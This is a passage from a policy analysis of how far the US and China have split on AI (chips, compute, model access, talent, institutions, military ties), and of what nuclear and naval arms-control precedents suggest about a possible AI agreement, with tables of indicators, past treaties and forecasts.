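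Bessent threatened sanctions, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism". In September three American security agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called the claims smears, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026). In Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the commerce ministry said that developers everywhere use distillation, that American companies have distilled Chinese models, and that Washington was using its security agencies to protect a monopoly.

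The ministry is right that distillation is common, but it did not answer Anthropic's more serious charge, about fraudulent accounts.

So far the dispute has had little effect on other countries, whose companies can still download Kimi K3. That would change if Washington punished foreign companies for using Chinese models, or if Beijing used its draft export controls to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights.

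### Investment and talent

Chinese AI companies now find it harder to raise American money. Since January 2025 the Treasury has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or AI of any size for military use. Congress wrote a wider version of these restrictions into law that December. Trump and Xi have moved in the other direction by agreeing to set up a Board of Investment. The Straits Times reports that it will discuss access to China for American companies and "increased predictability for Chinese companies". It seems unlikely to reopen investment in frontier models.

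The two countries have separated less in AI talent than in investment. According to the American think tank MacroPolo, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, and many of them worked in the United States. But the flow of talent from China to the United States is slowing. The number of Chinese students at American universities fell from about 290,000 in 2021–22 to about 266,000 in 2024–25, and Chinese officials have reportedly told some leading AI researchers not to visit the United States.

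A break between the two countries could resemble the June order, which barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using their own company's best models for 18 days. If Washington made such a ban permanent for Chinese citizens, many researchers would have to leave American companies, and China would be the obvious place for them to go.

### Rival institutions

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn. China presents it as a way for developing countries to share in AI and have a say over its rules. An organisation open to everyone does not by itself divide the world, but this one might if members received Chinese chips and models on special terms, or adopted technical standards that American products could not meet.

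The United States has two projects of its own. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, helps companies sell foreign customers complete packages of chips, models and applications. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched that December, is a group of countries that promise to cooperate on secure supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, which is not legally binding. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed early in 2026.

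A country's membership of Pax Silica is a poor guide to whether it can get chips. Singapore was an early signatory, but the November rule made it one of five countries that need licences. In July, by contrast, the Commerce Department let the Emirates' government and certain companies receive advanced chips without a licence, citing their promises to invest in American data centres. It also relaxed other controls on the Emirates because they had supported the war on Iran. Washington appears to be rewarding countries through separate deals rather than giving members common privileges, as a bloc would.

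American and Chinese engineers still work on AI standards in the same committee of the International Organization for Standardization. If either country left to write rival standards, manufacturers elsewhere might have to build two versions of their products. A rule requiring Pax Silica members to remove Chinese AI equipment would be an even sharper break.

### Military alignment

Military ties may be the most lasting, because armed forces that share intelligence and targeting software are hard to separate later. These ties have tightened on the American side. In 2025 NATO bought its own version of Palantir's Maven system, giving its command staff a tool much like the one American forces used against Iran. The July changes for the Emirates also ended American restrictions on support for their drone programmes.

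China has nothing comparable. It holds military exercises with Russia, but the two countries are not known to share an AI system for choosing targets. If they built one, or if the United States made its allies remove Chinese AI from every network linked to American forces, the military blocs would be much more distinct.

The American side is less united than it looks. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after contract talks broke down, and the company sued.

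### Trade ties and countries that buy from both

Trade between the two countries came close to stopping in April 2025, when American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125 percent. The governments agreed on a truce in May, extended it in August, and extended it for a year in November, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. As part of the November deal, the United States suspended a rule extending its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies. The suspension was to last until 9 November 2026 unless the government extended it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). China suspended its strictest controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets.

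In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said the American aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple". He described a Board of Trade that will choose $30 billion of goods in each direction for tariff cuts. Based on 2024 figures, the cuts would cover about a fifth of American exports to China and 7 percent of imports from it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

This is good evidence against a cold war as complete as the first one. It is weaker evidence against a split in AI, because the Board of Trade will deal only in "non-sensitive" goods, which presumably excludes advanced chips. Farm exports could grow while the technology industries separate. Lee (2026) reports in *China warns of retaliation if US sticks with robot ban* that the American telecommunications regulator banned imports of new Chinese robots and power inverters in July, partly to protect the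 building of AI data centres, and that China threatened to retaliate.

The 2025 Cairo Review article warned that American chip controls would block any international system for AI safety. That was too pessimistic, because the two governments began their AI dialogue with the controls in force. But the Chinese commerce ministry linked the dialogue to the controls in September, when it offered constructive talks on AI and warned against further action over distillation in the same statement.

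The best evidence against two AI blocs comes from countries that use both powers' technology. Japan, Singapore and India all belong to Pax Silica, yet developers and businesses in all three use Chinese open-weight models, and many run them on American chips. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet made these countries stop using the other's technology, although Washington could withhold its chips and Beijing could withhold the next generation of weights.

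The split has gone furthest in chips, where both governments are enforcing it, and is now spreading to rented compute. Models, researchers and standards still move between the two sides.

| Indicator | What to measure | Direction since 2022 | December 2026 | What would mark a real break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | China's share of Nvidia's revenue | Apart, with a partial reversal in early 2026 | Nvidia has stopped H200 shipments, and Beijing restricts imports | A frontier model trained only on Chinese chips, and large exports of those chips |
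| Rented compute | Chinese use of American chips in other countries | Grew quickly, until Washington moved to restrict it | A rule requiring licences above 12 million TPP | Chinese penalties for data centres that comply |
| Access to models | Who can use or download each power's best models | American access less certain, Chinese weights in wide use | Most countries can use both | American sanctions on foreign users of Chinese models, or an end to Chinese open weights |
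| Investment and talent | Cross-border funding, and where researchers study and work | Money apart quickly, people slowly | An American ban on funding large Chinese models, but mixed research teams | A permanent ban on Chinese citizens in American frontier laboratories |
| Standards and institutions | What membership obliges a country to do | Rival projects since 2025 | Loose commitments and a shared standards committee | A duty to exclude the other power's technology |
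| Military alignment | Which armed forces share AI systems | Closer on the American side | NATO has Maven, and China has no equivalent alliance | A joint Chinese and Russian targeting system, or an allied ban on Chinese AI |

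## What the historical comparisons can and cannot show

Chip sales and export licences show how far the two countries have separated, but not what they will do next. People who try to predict that usually argue from a historical case. Such an argument has three steps:

1. The old case and the new one share certain features.
2. Those features caused the outcome in the old case.
3. No difference in the new case cancels their effect.

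Many people stop after the first step. The Moscow hotline calmed a crisis in 1967, but that alone does not show that the AI incident channel will do the same. Although in both cases two armed rivals might mistake an accident for an attack, Soviet forces could check Johnson's message by watching the planes, and Chinese engineers have no such check on an AI agent. Without further evidence from the Americans, the comparison fails at the third step.

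### Kissinger and Allison's comparison

The best-known comparison with nuclear weapons is *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated with the Soviet Union as Nixon's national security adviser, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. It argues that even deadly enemies discovered "islands of shared interests". The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from other states, and each wanted the other to guard its weapons against theft. It suggests that the United States and China, as the only two AI superpowers, might find similar interests.

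They asked Biden and Xi to discuss the risks in person and appoint a joint group of scientists to advise them. In the long run, they wanted an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They rejected a pause in AI development, a ban and a global governing body, because similar nuclear proposals had failed when great powers would not give up their sovereignty. They also cautioned that history does not provide ready-made solutions.

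The shared features are real, but they did not produce every nuclear agreement in the same way. By Kissinger and Allison's own account, limits on missiles also depended on the fact that neither superpower could escape destruction in a nuclear war and that each could count the other's weapons. In 1962, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike.

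Other forms of cooperation demanded less of the two rivals. Allison's *The National Insecurity of AI* gives the example of permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. Once the United States and the Soviet Union both had the bomb, Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. An AI equivalent would be a reliable way to stop a runaway agent, and the United States and China would each benefit if the other's companies used it.

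This part of the comparison holds up well, but governments may hesitate to share better ways to control AI agents. Such methods also make the agents more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a missile more powerful.

### Five differences from nuclear weapons

Allison concluded in 2024 that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. Most of these differences make an agreement harder, though not always by as much as people assume.

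Governments owned the bomb, but companies own the leading AI models, so a government must control its companies before it can promise anything about their models. Allison thought it would be "sheer fantasy" for the United States to nationalise these companies. But in June 2026 a single government order led Anthropic to switch off two models. Companies have also published reports of accidents that a weapons laboratory would have kept secret, which helps rivals learn about a common danger.

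A government can scrap a warhead without losing anything its economy needs. Ferguson points out that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads but only 436 working reactors, so people have used nuclear fission more for weapons than for power. AI is used more for civilian purposes, so a broad limit on it would harm hospitals and software companies far more than a limit on missiles ever did. Negotiators' one advantage is that they have more to trade, such as access to chips.

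The superpowers could prove that they had destroyed a missile by cutting it up in view of a satellite or an inspector, but a company that deletes a model cannot prove that nobody kept a copy of its weights. This nearly rules out an agreement to give up existing models. The remaining options are limits on training new models or on how armies use them.

The SALT I talks took two and a half years, and the missiles changed little in that time. The AI models that negotiators set out to limit would be obsolete long before talks of that length ended. Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints in place before armed forces came to depend on AI, but that dependence has already begun. However, the speed of AI development does give a leader with a temporary advantage a reason to sign quickly.

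Everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and by the late 1960s a thousand extra warheads would not have let either superpower win a nuclear war. No comparable event has shown that an AI race can't be won or isn't worth winning, and Trump still says that whoever leads in AI wins. Of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI, this one most weakens the case for capping AI capability, because a government that thinks it can win will see a cap as giving up that chance. It matters much less for an agreement to share safety methods, which leaves both countries free to race.

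### AI companies and Mafia families

Ferguson also compares the leading American AI companies to the five Mafia families in the novel *The Godfather*, who fought over the new narcotics trade while the government was too weak to restrain them. He believes Project Glasswing, which Anthropic presented as a precaution, was really a threat to its rivals. In his view, either a dominant company or "the Feds" would have to bring order, and the companies would sign the pact he wants on holding back their strongest models.

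Like the AI industry, the Mafia's heroin trade had a few competitors, a lucrative new product and a weak regulator. But the Mafia used violence because its trade was illegal, not because of those shared features. Heroin dealers could not ask a court to enforce a contract, so they enforced their deals themselves. AI companies can sue, as Anthropic did when it fell out with the Pentagon this year.

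The end of the Mafia wars also fits Ferguson's proposal badly. The bosses had set up the Commission in 1931 to settle disputes between families, but it did not stop Vito Genovese from trying to have his rival Frank Costello killed in 1957. Congress authorised wiretaps in 1968 and passed a racketeering law in 1970, and prosecutors used these powers to convict the Commission's leaders in 1986. If the comparison supports anything, it supports a stronger regulator rather than a pact among companies. American competition law may also forbid rivals to agree to hold back products.

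Ferguson is more convincing when he connects the race between companies to the race between countries. He expects an agreement with China to leave the companies with less reason to rush. Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has raised more than $125 million and argues that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". A treaty that also bound China would weaken this argument, although the companies would still compete for customers.

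### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty is a closer precedent for a cap on AI, because it limited an expensive and fast-improving technology without any threat of mutual destruction. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could hardly afford. Japan's navy took about a third of the national budget. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by listing the ships each of the three should scrap.

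The treaty they signed the following February, together with France and Italy, set these totals:

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Battleship ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 1.67 |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the five countries agreed not to start any for ten years.

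Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American total instead of 60. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for less. Japan accepted the unequal limit because the United States and Britain promised in return not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which made Japan's smaller fleet stronger near home.

The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors. Foreign naval attachés could count battleships, which took years to build in shipyards they could observe, but they had no way to verify a ship's tonnage. Several Japanese cruisers secretly exceeded the limit of 10,000 tons per ship.

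Competition soon moved to the ships that the treaty restricted least. The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built many cruisers of the largest permitted size. A conference in 1927 failed to solve this, and the United States, Britain and Japan did not agree on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines until 1930. The treaty also let navies turn unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both launched planes against Pearl Harbor in 1941.

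Many Japanese officers saw the ratio as an insult. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, after he accepted the 1930 limits. Japan invaded Manchuria the next year. In 1934 it demanded naval equality, and when the United States and Britain refused, it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

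Dodge (2026) claims in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that Japan and Germany soon built far more tonnage than the Washington agreements permitted and suffered few consequences. Germany never joined the Washington treaty, and Japan kept its battleships within the permitted total until the treaty was ending. The claim is more accurate for Japan's cruisers. The treaty saved a lot of money and restrained battleships for 14 years, but it could not survive a Japanese government that wanted an empire in China.

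### Whether governments could ration compute like battleships

The Washington treaty limited the size of each battleship and the total tonnage of each fleet. The corresponding limits for AI would be a cap on each training run and a ration of chips for each country. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concentrates on training. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training, while people could keep using today's AI applications. A full ration would go further by fixing each country's share of computing power.

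Advanced chips resemble battleships in some useful ways. They are expensive, they come from very few factories, and in large numbers they need buildings that satellites can see. But a chip's usefulness changes much faster than a battleship's did. Suppose that China could have three-fifths as much compute as the United States, and that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024. If better algorithms spread equally to both countries, China would reach the starting American level in

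8 × log₂(5/3) ≈ 6 months.

That is close to the present gap between the two countries' models, so a ratio of 5 to 3 might suit a president who wanted to keep the current lead. But the limit would not hold back AI for long. Over a ten-year pause like the one in 1922, the compute needed would halve 15 times, and each chip could do the work of about 33,000 today. Even if progress were much slower, the limit would need revision every year or two.

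The starting point is also less favourable. Hughes based his ratio on existing fleets, but the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones. A ratio of 16 to 1 would be far more insulting to China than 5 to 3 was to Japan, while 5 to 3 would require either huge American cuts or years of Chinese growth. Chips are also harder to track than battleships were, and perhaps a million are unaccounted for. Unlike battleships, they are also needed for civilian services such as hospitals.

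If computing power were rationed, developers would put more effort into what the ration did not limit, such as better algorithms and training data, much as navies turned to cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships. A ration could still slow the race for a few years, particularly if it came with a cap on the largest training runs.

### Gray's objection and the best reply

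The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control succeeds only when countries don't need it. Enemies arm because their political aims conflict, and limits on weapons don't change those aims. Once the hostility fades, limits are easy to agree on but no longer matter much.

Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, restates this case with examples spanning a century. She argues that American officials have wrongly believed that trade makes rivals peaceful, that negotiation itself improves relations, that rivals arm mainly in response to the United States, that they reason as Americans do, and that they will keep their promises. Her evidence is strongest on the last point. Germany broke the Versailles Treaty from the start, and the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention.

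Her remedies are milder than her criticism. She proposes that a "red team" challenge American assumptions during every negotiation, and that Congress ask beforehand which violations are likely and how the government would respond. Supporters of an AI agreement could adopt both ideas.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply Gray's view to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap, because AI is a general capability that depends on chips, energy and talent. (According to a footnote, Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument.) They want the United States to deny China these inputs instead.

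Their claim that inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing power is in tension with their call for strict controls on cloud access and on chips already sold, because those controls would require officials to know where the chips are and who uses them. They concede that current enforcement is leaky. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services.

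The best reply to Gray is that enemies can share a particular interest while remaining enemies. On 8 May 1972 Nixon announced the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were supplying an army at war with the United States. He signed the ABM Treaty and SALT I in Moscow 18 days later. The ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence lasted 30 years. Dodge objects that the Soviet Union then added many nuclear warheads. It did, but SALT I did not limit warheads, and the United States was adding them too.

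Gray's claim is also hard to disprove. If every signed treaty counts as evidence that hostility had already eased, no treaty could count against the claim. A fair test needs a measure of hostility that does not depend on whether a treaty was signed. Vaynman's count of about 225 agreements between adversaries since 1713 at least suggests that rivalry does not rule out agreement.

Trump's adviser David Sacks makes a narrower objection, telling Fox News that AI differs from the Soviet case because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). American leaders did not trust Soviet ones either, so the lack of trust does not set AI apart. His point about verification is stronger. He is probably right about military software and small hidden sites, but too pessimistic about very large training runs.

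Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that the two countries do not trust each other and proposes shared warning signs with enforceable brakes. Each country would need to be confident enough that the other had braked too, so the proposal depends on the checks that Sacks thinks are impossible.

Gray's argument is most persuasive about limits on AI's overall ability, which both governments consider vital to their power. It is weaker about a runaway agent or a stolen model, because neither government gains from the other's failure to prevent such incidents.

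### Successes and failures side by side

A lasting agreement seems to need a common danger, acceptable terms, a definable object, workable checks and a political opening. Past attempts met these conditions to very different degrees:

| Attempt | Common danger | Acceptable terms | Definable object | Workable checks | Political opening | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Partly (cost) | Yes, at first | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Lasted 14 years |
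| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No agreement |
| Hydrogen bomb pledge, 1949 | Yes | Untested | Yes | Partly | No | Never offered |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still in force |
| Underground test ban, 1963 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | No agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Nine nuclear powers today |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Secret Soviet breach |
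| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | ABM limits lasted 30 years |
| Anti-satellite talks, 1978–79 | Partly | No | No | No | Briefly | No agreement |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted about 30 years |
| Cap on frontier AI, December 2026 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No formal talks on one |

Including failed proposals in the comparison shows that a common danger is not enough to produce a treaty, since the Baruch Plan addressed the same danger as the later nuclear treaties and failed. Workable checks distinguish the lasting agreements from the rest much better than a common danger does. However, anyone who scores these cases already knows how they ended, which makes it tempting to call a plan's terms unacceptable because it failed. The conditions also affect each other. For example, inspections became workable in 1987 partly because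 Gorbachev was willing to accept them.

Lists of precedents usually omit the proposed pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb, because no negotiation took place. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who were advising the American government, proposed in October 1949 that countries make this pledge. The bomb would be far more powerful than existing atomic weapons, and they thought other countries could probably detect a test. Truman ordered work on it three months later without proposing the pledge to Moscow, and both countries had tested one by 1955. The precedent is discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop AI before its next leap in ability.

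Even before Xi's September visit, the political opening for a deal on AI was only partial. The L.A. Times article *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) quotes no official who promised a deal and reports that Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate, though one American official believed that the Chinese security minister's public warning about AI matched private thinking in Xi's government.

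### Published forecasts

Forecasters have made numerical estimates for some of these questions. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has run several, including *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* and the related questions in *Forecasting AI Futures*. Sentinel, a group of experienced forecasters, gave an estimate in *NATO may shoot down Russian jets next time, US gov may shutdown* (2025). Manifold, where people trade with play money, has a market on artificial general intelligence (AGI) titled *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*.

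| Date of estimate | Source | Event | Chance | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Metaculus | Both countries sign a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development" before 2030 | 35% | 19 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | The same | 26% | 26 |
| July 2025 | Metaculus | Both are party to such a treaty in 2030 | 19% | Not given |
| October 2025 | Metaculus | The same | 16% | 22 |
| September 2025 | Sentinel | China and the United States "agree on regulations for AI" by the end of 2026 | 1.3% | Not given |
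| March 2026 | Manifold | An international moratorium on frontier AGI by the end of 2033 | 23% | 9 traders |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | An "agreement to limit frontier AI development" before 2029 | 9% | 144 |

Differences in the questions' wording explain part of the spread in the forecasts. A treaty that only monitored AI would satisfy either Metaculus treaty question, but it would not limit frontier development. The 9 percent estimate is the most relevant to arms control and comes from by far the most forecasters. All these figures predate the September and November summits. With only 19 or 26 volunteers, a change of several points doesn't mean much. Sentinel's low estimate looks sound with less than a month to go, since the two governments have agreed to talk but have not published any joint regulation.

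Forecasts of further separation are scarcer. In June 2026, 58 Metaculus forecasters put the probability for a question titled "Chinese Model Chinese Chips" at 69 percent. Another 56 gave Amazon's cloud business a 5 percent chance of buying a Chinese-designed AI chip by 2028, and Google's 3 percent. These estimates fit a world with two chip industries. On trade, Sentinel estimated in October 2025 a 20 percent chance that American tariffs on China would exceed 100 percent on 3 November 2026. Trump and Xi extended their truce within weeks of that forecast.
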